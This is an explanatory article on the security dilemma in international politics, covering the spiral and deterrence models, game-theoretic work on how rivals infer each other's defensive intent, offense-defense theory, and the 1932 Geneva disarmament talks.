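# The security dilemma and how rivals learn each other's defensive intent

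## What is the security dilemma, and how does a spiral start?

The security dilemma is a situation in international politics in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government that fears attack enlarges its army. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the larger army is for, so it enlarges its own, and the first government now has more to fear than when it started. The two can end up in an arms race or a war that both wanted to avoid, even if neither wants anything that belongs to the other. Scholars named the idea around 1950 and developed it for armies, navies and nuclear weapons. Some now apply it to the competition between states over advanced artificial intelligence.

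The security dilemma stems from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted this with life inside a country. A householder who worries about crime can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood, and only criminals have reason to mind. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended.

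The argument also depends on what states want. A security seeker wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe, while a greedy state would expand at others' expense even if it felt safe. These terms describe motives, not conduct, and a state content with its borders may still start a war if it thinks its safety depends on one. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, chose the word "greedy" partly for this reason. The usual label for a security seeker, "status quo power", suggests a state that leaves its neighbours alone.

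### Herz, Butterfield and the other side's fear

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing with the atomic bomb and a world of two blocs in mind, but he thought the problem was as old as human society. He wrote that it arises wherever groups live alongside each other without belonging to a higher unity. Such groups worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the groups keep competing for power.

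The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a very similar problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951). Herz traced the fear to the way groups live together, while Butterfield was more concerned with how well leaders can understand each other's minds. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), he found the "irreducible dilemma" in leaders' inability to enter into the other side's counter-fear. A government vividly feels its own fear of a rival and knows that it means no harm itself, but it cannot feel the rival's fear of it, so it has trouble seeing how its own precautions could look like a threat.

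According to Wheeler (2008), in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome this mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed. Booth and Wheeler's position seems easier to defend than Butterfield's. They hold that some understanding of a rival, even some empathy, is usually possible, but that national security planners want a very high degree of confidence before they act on it, because a mistake could end in defeat and occupation.

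### The railway to Seistan

In the first footnote of his 1978 article, Jervis reproduces part of a British army memorandum from 1903. W. G. Nicholson wrote it for the Committee of Imperial Defence about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered three cases. If only Britain built a line to Seistan, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out. Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but it would avoid being much worse off, as it would be if only Russia built. He concluded that the balance of advantage lay with extending the British line from Quetta, in British India.

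A railway carries troops in either direction, but Nicholson counted the line as defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did. A Russian staff officer could have written the same memorandum with the names exchanged. Jervis instead objects that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. The omission is odd because, on Nicholson's own reasoning, two railways would leave Britain about as secure as none, at considerable expense.

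### Two games

Two rivals deciding whether to arm face four possible outcomes: both hold back, both arm, only the first arms, or only the second arms. Game theorists describe a conflict by how each side ranks these outcomes, and two rankings matter here.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most prefers to arm while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual arming, and holding back alone. Arming is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does. If the two sides meet only once, both arm, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming.

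The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Several hunters surround a stag, and they will all eat well if they stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter most prefers sharing the stag, followed by catching a rabbit while the others wait, then everyone chasing rabbits, and finally waiting alone. A hunter therefore leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. Jervis adds that voicing this doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others grounds to doubt him.

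Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each side, from best to worst, and let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming yields 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and restraint yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*). Arming is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so trust doesn't affect the choice. In the stag hunt, restraint yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. But if being caught unarmed means conquest, and is worth −10 instead of 1, restraint is better only when *p* is above 12/13, or about 92 per cent. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint, but each must be nearly certain that the other will hold back before it makes sense to do the same.

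Jervis reaches the same point without the arithmetic: the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A man who will starve tonight without food may take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and thinks well of his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had the sea around it and stable politics at home, and it could wait until an aggressor had shown his aims. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not. In Jervis's judgment the dilemma was acute for Austria and its neighbours, and for Britain it was not. (How easy it is to attack, and whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, also make it milder or worse.)

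Two states that seek only security are in a situation closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants the other's territory and arms are expensive, so both like mutual restraint best, whereas a greedy state would rather arm while the other is disarmed. The stag hunt is not a perfect fit, because even a state with no desire for conquest can find a lead in arms attractive. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour who is satisfied today may not be satisfied in ten years. A state may also try to control resources beyond its borders in case supplies fail in wartime, which Jervis counts as part of the reason for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma for much of the 1978 article, reasoning that when the game repeats indefinitely he can analyse it in much the same terms as the stag hunt.

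### How a spiral starts

The security dilemma is a situation that two states can be in without growing more suspicious of each other over time. A spiral is a process in which each round of measures leaves both sides more convinced that the other is hostile.

Suppose that Britain had taken Nicholson's advice and built the line, purely to defend India. Planners in St Petersburg now see a railway that can bring British troops towards Persia. They must decide whether the line is for self-protection or whether Britain means to change things to its own advantage, which Booth and Wheeler call a dilemma of interpretation. They must then decide whether to reply in kind or to reassure Britain, which is the dilemma of response. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that nobody intended, while misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. Suppose the Russians build a line of their own as a precaution.

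The dilemma becomes a spiral when British officials misread Russia's response. They know that their railway was defensive and assume the Russians know it too, so they conclude that Russia acted out of ambition rather than fear. Britain therefore strengthens its garrisons. The Russians take this as confirmation of the hostility that the railway had only suggested, and they respond again. Most of the evidence each government has of the other's hostility is now a reaction to its own actions.

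Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, argued that leaders' rigid images of their own and their opponents' intentions make the dilemma worse. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), policymakers underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side understands this. They then mistake hostility they provoked for unprovoked malice. A second cause in the notes, less about individual psychology, is that countries teach flattering histories of themselves, so their citizens and leaders do not know what grievances others hold against them.

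A conflict can feed itself without either side making a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals* (2018), Van Evera points out that a state may know its measures threaten others, expect a hostile response, and go ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls this a tragedy and prefers to class it as a security dilemma, keeping the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception. His examples of misperception include the American advance towards the Yalu river in 1950, when Washington failed to realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping US forces away from the river. To prevent such blunders, he recommends that states study their rivals' interests and be honest about their own past conduct, but this would do little for two states that already understand each other and are still unsafe.

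### When firmness helps and when it hurts

The spiral model suggests conciliating the rival, because threats will frighten it further. The 1976 book also presents the deterrence model, in which conciliation leads to war. In this model, conflict comes from a greedy state that doubts its opponent's firmness. When a government makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, the greedy state concludes that its threats worked and demands more. By the time the government decides to stand firm, the greedy state no longer believes the warnings and pushes too far.

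Glaser spells out what one has to believe for this to hold. The adversary is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. It reads concessions as weakness, and it judges the defender's resolve on one issue by what the defender did on others. It also understands that the defender is *not* greedy. In the spiral model the rival is afraid because it cannot see the first state's harmless intentions. In the deterrence model it sees them well enough and takes advantage of them. (Glaser warns readers against equating this model with deterrence theory in general, which makes far fewer assumptions about the adversary.)

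Firmness feeds the conflict in one model and prevents it in the other, so a government has to judge which kind of rival it faces. In a passage of his 1976 book, quoted in part in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of student notes, Jervis advises people who debate policy to first recognise what they are arguing about. The effect of a threat or a friendly initiative depends largely on the other side's intentions and perceptions, so disputes over policy are often disputes about those. Jervis says the debaters should then ask what the adversary could do that would bear on the question. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because one would expect an arms build-up from both a frightened state and a greedy one.

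According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when what it demands would help it take more later. They are riskiest with an aggressor who knows that he is one, because he will assume that others know it too and will read any concession as weakness. The notes suggest that appeasement may be safer with aggressors who do not see themselves that way. This test is of limited use because a government would need to know how its rival sees itself, which is roughly what Butterfield thought it could never know.

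Glaser mainly objects that the two models leave out some of the rivals a government may face. He treats greed and insecurity as separate traits, each a matter of degree. The deterrence model assumes an adversary that is greedy and secure, while the spiral model assumes one that is insecure but not greedy. A state can also be both greedy and insecure, and Glaser considers this the most important type that the models overlook. Pressure makes such a state more afraid, while concessions may tempt it. He also doubts that threats and reassurances work only by changing what individual leaders believe, because these policies can also shift the balance of power between factions inside the rival state.

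Jervis suggested that a government that does not know which model applies should design its policy around that uncertainty. Glaser observes that this can lead to the same policies as those suited to an adversary that is both greedy and insecure. In both cases, the defender has reason to be able to stop an attack without adding to the rival's fear. Glaser thinks this tends to count against offensive military doctrines but does not rule them out.

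Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether insecurity led a state to war. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked war in 1914. Glaser argues that this, if true, would not rule out the spiral model for that case. It would show that the war was not primarily an accident, but a critic would still have to show that insecurity was not what made the Germans want war.

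## Why is it not enough that both sides want only to be safe?

Two states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, because what each does depends on what it thinks the other thinks of it. Consider a stag hunt in which a security seeker receives these payoffs:

| | The rival restrains | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It arms | 3 | 2 |

If a security seeker thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, its own restraint is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth *p* + 2, so restraint is at least as good as arming when *p* is 2/3 or more. A greedy state arms whatever it expects its rival to do, so a security seeker that sees more than a 1/3 chance that its rival is greedy does better to arm too.

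This threshold concerns first-order beliefs, which are what one state believes about the other's aims. Second-order beliefs are what a state thinks the other believes about its own aims. Suppose that A and B both want only security, and each is certain that the other does too. But A thinks B sees a 40 per cent chance that A is greedy, and B thinks A sees the same chance that B is. A therefore believes that B sees at most a 60 per cent chance of A showing restraint. That is below the 2/3 threshold, so A expects B to arm. A would then get 0 from restraint and 2 from arming, so it arms, and B arms by the same reasoning. Each gets 2, although both would have got 4 if neither had armed.

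Neither state is greedy here, and neither suspects the other of greed. Their only mistake is that each thinks the other suspects it of greed. The outcome doesn't correct this mistake, because each expected the other to arm and then saw it do so. Neither has to become more suspicious, because each can attribute the other's weapons to fear.

Doubt on one side can lead both to arm. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) point out in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* that peace requires mutual trust. Suppose everyone knows that A is a security seeker, but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is greedy, and B knows this. A arms because it is afraid of B. B has no doubts about A's motives, but it knows that A will arm, so it arms too. Even enough trust on both sides doesn't guarantee restraint, because if each side expects the other to arm, for whatever reason, arming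 is still the best reply.

### When a build-up should raise fear

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built both kinds of belief into a model of an arms race in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In the model, chance makes each state either greedy or a security seeker. Each state then gathers private intelligence about the other, which is right more often than it is wrong. A report that the other state is greedy makes a state fearful, while a report that it seeks security leaves it trusting. Neither state knows the other's motives or which report the other received. The states then interact over two rounds and can build weapons only in the first, since weapons bought in the last round could not be used in a later war. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

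In the version that produces a spiral, only a trusting security seeker refrains from building. A build-up therefore comes from either a greedy state or a frightened one, and the observer has to judge which is more likely. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival is greedy, and thinks one in four security seekers in the rival's position would be frightened enough to build. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would build out of greed and 20 out of fear, so a build-up should raise the probability of greed from 20 to 50 per cent. If the observer thinks three in four security seekers would be frightened enough to build, the probability rises only to 25 per cent. If it thinks all of them would build, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

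A build-up should raise fear whenever a greedy state is more likely to build than a security seeker is. How much it should raise my fear of you depends on a second-order belief about how frightened of me you are. This is why Kydd needs two levels of uncertainty. If states differed only in greed, the model could not separate a security seeker that builds from one that does not. Conversely, a state that refrains from building shows that it is a trusting security seeker, and suspicion of it falls.

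A *fearful* security seeker finds it harder to hold back. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which an arms race and a war would be costly, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. One possible explanation is that such a state expects little good from a race or a war anyway, so it gains more by calming its rival, even though a weak state would seem to have the most to lose from going without weapons. Its restraint is then a costly signal, which is informative because a greedy state would be less willing to send it. Kydd adds that the risk of holding back has to be moderate. If there is almost no risk, greedy states will hold back too, and if the risk is very high, the security seeker cannot take it.

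### How a small chance of greed spreads

With the payoffs in the table, a security seeker can still stay unarmed when there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, because 95 per cent is well above 2/3. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that a chance this small, or far smaller, can make everyone arm. They get this result by letting security seekers differ from one another. Each state in their model has its own cost of arming, which includes political and moral costs as well as money, and only that state knows it. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss, and a state that arms alone makes a gain. The greedy states are those whose cost is below this gain, so they arm whatever the rival does.

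Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the gain from arming alone is 0.5, and the loss from being the only one unarmed is 12. The 5 per cent of states with costs below 0.5 are then greedy. A state with a cost of 1 would rather that nobody armed, but a 5 per cent chance of facing a greedy rival is enough to make it arm. So is every state with a cost up to about 1.1, which raises the share that arms to 11 per cent. That higher risk leads states with costs up to 1.7 to arm, then 2.5, then 3.4, and after nine rounds of this reasoning everyone arms. This can happen without any provocation, because each government can work through all the rounds before it orders any weapons.

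The fear reaches everyone only if each newly frightened group is large enough to frighten the next. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds if, for every cost *c*, the share of states with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*, where *d* is the loss from being the only one unarmed. The fear stops spreading if states with low costs are rare. It also stops in the example if the loss is 8 instead of 12, because states with costs above 8 would rather stay unarmed even against an armed rival. Only 20 per cent of states would then arm, according to a formula for evenly spread costs in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011).

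Distrust also has to be mutual. If everyone knew that B's cost was 5, B could safely ignore a 5 per cent risk that A is greedy. A would know this, so only a greedy A would have reason to arm. It can therefore be enough for one side to make its motives plain when the doubt about the other is small. This is not enough when the doubt is large, as in the example for Acemoglu and Wolitzky's point about mutual trust, where the remaining doubt was 40 per cent.

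I would not take the result to mean that remote risks usually cause arms races, because leaders would have to follow a long chain of reasoning and believe that their rivals follow it too. But the first few steps are fairly easy, and in the example those steps alone make the share of states that arm five times as large.

### Whether talking helps

Talking is not enough to reassure two security seekers, even when only fear divides them, because every state wants its rival to restrain, whatever it plans to do itself. In the table, a state that means to restrain gets 4 if its rival restrains and 0 if its rival arms, while a state that means to arm gets 3 and 2 in the same two cases. Both kinds of state therefore have a reason to call themselves peaceful. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that making them does not itself change the sender's payoff, whether they are true or false. They can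 even backfire. Kydd recalls a 1907 interview in which the Kaiser claimed that Germany was building its navy against Japan, which worsened relations with Britain.

Cheap talk can still help in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Before deciding whether to arm, each side says either "hawk" or "dove". Peaceable states say "dove", and so do the toughest states, which hope to arm against a rival that trusts them. The states in between say "hawk". They are fairly ready to arm but mostly want to match their rival. If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other is not one of the toughest states. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", neither arms unless it is one of the toughest states.

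The in-between states accept more arms races in exchange for knowing what the rival will do. When they identify themselves, the group that says "dove" no longer includes the states that would become frightened next. A peaceable state that hears "dove" now has to worry only about the toughest states. If those are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

Foreign ministries seem unlikely to follow this code. Baliga and Sjöström offer some historical parallels. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it, while Hitler signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. These cases illustrate the strategies but are a weak test of the model. Talk also helps only if both sides expect it to mean something. If each ignores the other's messages, neither has a reason to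 choose its own carefully.

A third party can use talk to make matters worse. In a model from a 2011 article, an extremist in country A wants conflict and knows how ready A's leader is to arm. He stages a provocation only when it will tip the leader into arming. Country B knows this, so it is more likely to arm when it sees one. But B also worries when there is no provocation, because the extremist doesn't need one if A's leader is already determined to arm. Both countries end up worse off than they would be without him, even though everybody knows what he is doing. Neither can safely ignore him while it expects the other to react.

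*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) reaches bleaker results for cases where states are unsure how much an attacker would gain. Two states can each be certain that the other is trustworthy and still fail to cooperate, because each may doubt what the other believes about it, or what the other thinks it believes, and so on. In several versions of the model, talking first does not help.

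### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

In the discussion so far, states have seen each other's actions correctly, if at all. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it currently trusts you.

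Their example is Athens and Sparta. Sparta mistrusts Athens if it does not know whether the Athenians want to dominate the Peloponnese. It misperceives Athens if a junior Athenian commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wanted and Sparta takes this for their policy. The two misunderstand each other if Sparta sees an Athenian naval build-up as a threat while the Athenians think they are only preserving the status quo and assume Sparta sees it that way too.

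Mistrust and misperception make each other worse. Suppose that A moves first and B responds to what it sees, with the payoffs in the table. B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is greedy, well below the 1/3 at which it would have to arm. But when A holds back, B wrongly sees it arming one time in five. If B sees weapons, there are two possible explanations: a greedy A, at 10 per cent, or a false alarm, at 18 per cent (a fifth of the remaining 90). The chance that A is greedy is now 10/28, or about 36 per cent, which is just over 1/3. B therefore arms, and two security seekers fall into conflict one time in five.

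Worse intelligence would be safer in this case. If B misread restraint three times in ten, an alarm would raise the probability of greed to only 27 per cent, and B would sensibly ignore it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit James Fearon with the general point that moderately reliable signals can be the most dangerous. Such signals are reliable enough to act on but wrong often enough to cause trouble.

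Moving in turn also makes arming less attractive, because if B responds to what it sees, A can no longer hope to arm alone. With these payoffs, A can tolerate more doubt about B than if they moved at the same time, as long as B misreads restraint less than a quarter of the time.

Misunderstanding matters when the game repeats and the states take turns moving first. If A finds out each time B misreads it, two states that want only security eventually learn each other's motives and settle into peace. If A does not find out, it may assume that B saw its restraint, so B's later hostility looks unprovoked. A single misperception can therefore start a long conflict, which under some conditions becomes permanent because the two sides stop learning about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar gap in the reactions to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives.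 Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

These results depend on the strong simplifying assumption that each state in the repeated game cares only about the current round, so it never holds back to improve relations later. Real governments sometimes do, and they may escape some of the traps.

### Bias or reasonable fear?

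The psychological explanation of the spiral is that states think their own peaceful aims are obvious, so they mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one. Baliga and Sjöström read Jervis as blaming irrationality, and quote his claim that the spiral theory is correct partly because "the actors do not understand it or follow its prescriptions". This reading fairly represents part of his work, but he also gave much weight to mistrust that involves no psychological error. In Kydd's explanation, even a government that reasons perfectly well should become more suspicious when a rival builds weapons, if greedy states are more likely to build them.

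A build-up raises suspicion under both explanations, but the bias raises it too far. In the earlier example, the observer reckoned that one in four security seekers would be frightened enough to build, and a build-up raised the probability of greed from 20 to 50 per cent. A government that thinks its own harmlessness is obvious might put the share at one in twenty, and the same build-up would then raise the probability to 83 per cent. A historian who finds that suspicion grew after a build-up has therefore learned little about which explanation is right.

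A better test is whether governments make allowance for a rival's fear. If the psychological explanation is right, they should underrate that fear even when they have good evidence of it, and grow more suspicious after a build-up that any frightened state would have undertaken. If Kydd is right, a build-up of that kind should leave suspicion roughly where it was, and restraint that carries some risk should reduce it. (Laboratory tests are useful here because the experimenter knows the players' true payoffs.)

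Even if security seekers often ended up in conflict with each other, that would not prove that governments are biased. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd later argued that spirals between two security seekers are probably a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves, while the psychological account suggests they are more common. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in a repeated game such conflicts can be quite likely even as misperception becomes vanishingly rare.

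The two explanations, bias and reasonable fear, differ more in their remedies than in their predictions. If bias is the problem, the kind of study that Van Evera recommends can help a good deal, especially if someone argues the rival's case before officials respond. This takes few resources and does not require the rival to change anything. If the fear is reasonable, the government needs evidence that a greedy rival would be unwilling to supply, or a way to make mistakes less damaging.

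If being the only side unarmed were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. In the opening example, A thought B could put the chance of A's restraint at 60 per cent at most, and B thought the same of A. With the lower threshold, this would be enough for both to hold back, even though neither trusted the other more than before.

Kydd's argument shows that a spiral can occur without bias, but not that governments are unbiased. In his model, greedy states and security seekers draw the same conclusions from the same public information, though he accepts that psychology may make their conclusions differ. Most likely, fear of a rival is often reasonable and governments often exaggerate it. If so, teaching governments to see themselves as their rivals do would slow many spirals, but it would not end those in which both sides have good reason to be afraid.

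## When can a rival tell a defensive measure from an offensive one?

A fixed gun in a concrete fort cannot be used to invade, but a tank can be used to invade or to stop an invasion. A government whose neighbour builds only forts therefore has less to fear, and can be surer of its neighbour's intentions, than one whose neighbour builds tanks. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first, which this example illustrates, is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell forces that serve defense from those that serve attack. The second is the offense-defense balance, or how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with protecting and holding it.

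### How the two variables work

The offense-defense balance affects arms races because it determines whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. It also affects crises because it determines whether states, with the forces they already have, do better to strike first or to wait. Jervis thinks technology and geography largely determine the balance in both cases. Oceans and mountains help the defender, while bombers that an enemy can destroy on the ground help whoever strikes first.

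In a simple model, whether an arms race dies out depends on both the offense-defense balance and distinguishability. Suppose a state must spend *r* dollars to offset each dollar of attacking force, and a share *s* of whatever either side buys could also serve in an attack. If A spends $100 million on its own protection, B must spend $100 million × *r* × *s* to be as safe as before. If *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, defense is cheap but everything could serve in an attack. B spends $50 million, A answers with $25 million, and the race dies out as their combined spending approaches $200 million. If *r* is 1.2 and *s* is still 1, B spends $120 million, A answers with $144 million, and spending keeps growing. But if *r* stays at 1.2 and *s* falls to 0.25, B spends $30 million, A answers with $9 million, and the race dies out again.

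The race dies out whenever *r* × *s* is below 1. If *s* is zero, B need not respond, however strong the offense is. This is why Jervis says that an advantage for the defense can only ease the dilemma, while a difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, found a gap in Jervis's account of such races. The account explains why A is less safe after B's reply than just before it, but not why A should be less safe than before either side bought anything. In the example, with *r* at 1.2 and *s* at 1, A would need $144 million to offset B's reply but has bought only $100 million of protection, so it is less safe than at the start. With *r* at 0.5, A would need only $25 million, so it is safer than at the start. This suggests that a build-up can buy real military safety when defense is cheap, though it may still make the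 rival more suspicious.

### Four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| World | How severe is the dilemma? | Why? | Jervis's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage, forces look alike | Very severe ("doubly dangerous") | States cannot protect themselves without threatening others, and attack is the best protection | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
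| Defense has the advantage, forces look alike | Moderate | Arms alarm the rival, but add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's | Most periods of history |
| Offense has the advantage, forces differ | There may be none, but aggression is possible | Security seekers can buy forces that threaten nobody, but these may not be enough | None; he imagines nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines which are easy to hunt |
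| Defense has the advantage, forces differ | None ("doubly stable") | Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive forces, and an aggressor's purchases give it away | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons |

For most of history, defense has had the advantage, but offensive and defensive forces have looked alike. Attackers usually struggle against fortifications, but the armies and mobile guns that support a fort can also advance. Under these conditions, a rival learns little from the kinds of weapons a state buys. The quantity is better evidence, although Jervis warns that a state may arm heavily only because it is frightened.

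The two worlds in which offensive and defensive forces can be told apart are much harder to find in the historical record. Jervis's only example is Europe as it would have been if its leaders had known better, and this is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces there for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. He also concedes that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers avoided war in a series of earlier crises. The table is more useful for showing what would ease the dilemma than for classifying historical periods.

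### What a choice of forces can reveal

When defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening others, and its choice of forces is evidence of its intent. By Kydd's reasoning about build-ups, buying weapons reveals little about intent if security seekers and aggressors both need them. But if security seekers can manage with forts, buying siege guns suggests that a state has aggressive aims.

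In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. The same reasoning gives states that seek only security some warning of an aggressor, because an aggressor has to build offensive forces before it can use them, which usually takes time and is hard to hide.

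But security seekers sometimes buy offensive forces too. Building on Jervis, *The Security Dilemma Revisited* gives four reasons. Offense may have such a large advantage that defense alone is not enough. The state may have to attack to keep a promise to defend an ally. Between the wars, for example, France could help its allies in Eastern Europe only by attacking Germany. A state may also need to retake land lost at the start of a war, or it may hope to deter war by threatening to counterattack.

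Greedy states also buy defensive forces. Jervis points out that criminals, like policemen, can use bulletproof vests. A new line of forts is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. A rival learns more from what the state lacks, such as the means to advance beyond the forts.

Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive forces, whatever its motives, so buying them reveals little. A state would have to make large concessions to show that it means no harm. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive forces differ and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. If so, rivals do not learn the most about each other in the safest world in Jervis's table, although they also have less need to learn there.

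Jervis thought that states tend to assume the worst when a rival's military purchase doesn't reveal its intent. Glaser calls this a logical mistake, because an observer who has learned nothing about the rival's intent should keep its earlier opinion. A state may still be wise to prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely, but its own preparations don't prove that the rival is hostile.

### Forts, shelters and missile shields

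Fortifications are the easiest military measure to recognise as defensive because they cannot occupy another state's territory. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them poses little threat. Jervis puts early-warning systems in the same group, along with Russia's use of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

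Even forts can alarm other countries, though. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that Central European countries would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realised that France could not enter German territory. The forts did not threaten France, but they made it safer for Germany to threaten countries that counted on French help.

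Missile defense and civil defense alarm a nuclear rival because both could protect a state from retaliation. During the Cold War neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In this setting, Jervis counts a missile aimed at cities as defensive, because a state could credibly threaten to use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. He counts protection of the cities as offensive, because a state that could save its people with interceptors or shelters would have less to fear from retaliation and could try to change the status quo by force or threats.

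Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one of them builds a defense that can stop 50. Against a full attack the defense is nearly useless, because 950 warheads get through. But if the owner strikes first and destroys all but 50 of the rival's warheads, the defense can stop all the warheads the rival has left. The owner may want the system only as insurance against an accidental launch, but the rival can't tell that from the interceptors and still has to consider that they could support a first strike.

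A rival may judge a defense more by what it protects than by how it works. Some Cold War arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they would protect the ability to retaliate. Hardened silos are reassuring for the same reason, but highly accurate warheads are alarming because they can destroy the other side's missiles before launch.

In 1978 Jervis thought that missile submarines offered the best way to escape the security dilemma. The submarines were poor at finding one another, and their missiles were probably not accurate enough to hit many military targets, so each side could build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. The offensive measure was anti-submarine warfare. A state could show restraint by not pursuing it, but it might also want anti-submarine forces to protect its shipping, or do the research to find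 out whether its own submarines were safe. Jervis expected that a state which knew it would not take advantage of its own cities being safe from attack would assume that its anti-submarine programme did not make its rival feel threatened. The same mistake about a rival's fear drives the conflict in the spiral model.

### The attempt at Geneva

At the World Disarmament Conference, which the League of Nations opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates tried to base a treaty on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. If every state gave up the weapons most useful for attack, each would be safer without having to trust the others' intentions. In a message to the conference in 1933, President Roosevelt promised that defenses would then "automatically" become impregnable.

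At the disarmament talks between the world wars, most nations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery were most useful to an aggressor, since an attacker has to break through fortifications, while a defender can usually manage with lighter guns. A committee of military experts classed weapons as purely defensive if they could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay.

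Delegates in 1932 disagreed about many of the weapons and forces they tried to classify as offensive or defensive. The Germans claimed that French forts were offensive, because forts along a frontier can shelter an army preparing to cross it. The French said that an army of citizens serving short terms was fit mainly for defense, and the Germans disagreed. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The French foreign minister concluded that the only way to know was to ask about the intentions of the country that owned it. That would have made a list of offensive weapons pointless, because delegates wanted one so that they would not have to judge intentions.

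Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, argued persuasively that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive even though no fine line separated the two. Jervis largely agrees, and his comparison of France and Germany shows how a partial list of offensive weapons could have helped. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, but Germany needed them even if France had none, because they offered its only chance of breaking through the French lines. A ban on tanks would therefore have hindered a state that wanted conquest far more than one that did not.

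The delegates' trouble with definitions only partly explains why the conference failed. Hitler's government withdrew in October 1933. It wanted to change the status quo, and no definition of a heavy tank would have persuaded it to give up the means of doing so.

### Judging forces instead of weapons

Critics of offense-defense theory, the name given to the work built on Jervis's two variables, often return to the problem that troubled the delegates. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists their standard objections: weapons cannot be classified as offensive or defensive, states misjudge the balance, and other factors matter more. Some critics say the defense always has the advantage, so the balance cannot explain why war comes at some times and not others. Others say states shape the balance to suit their plans.

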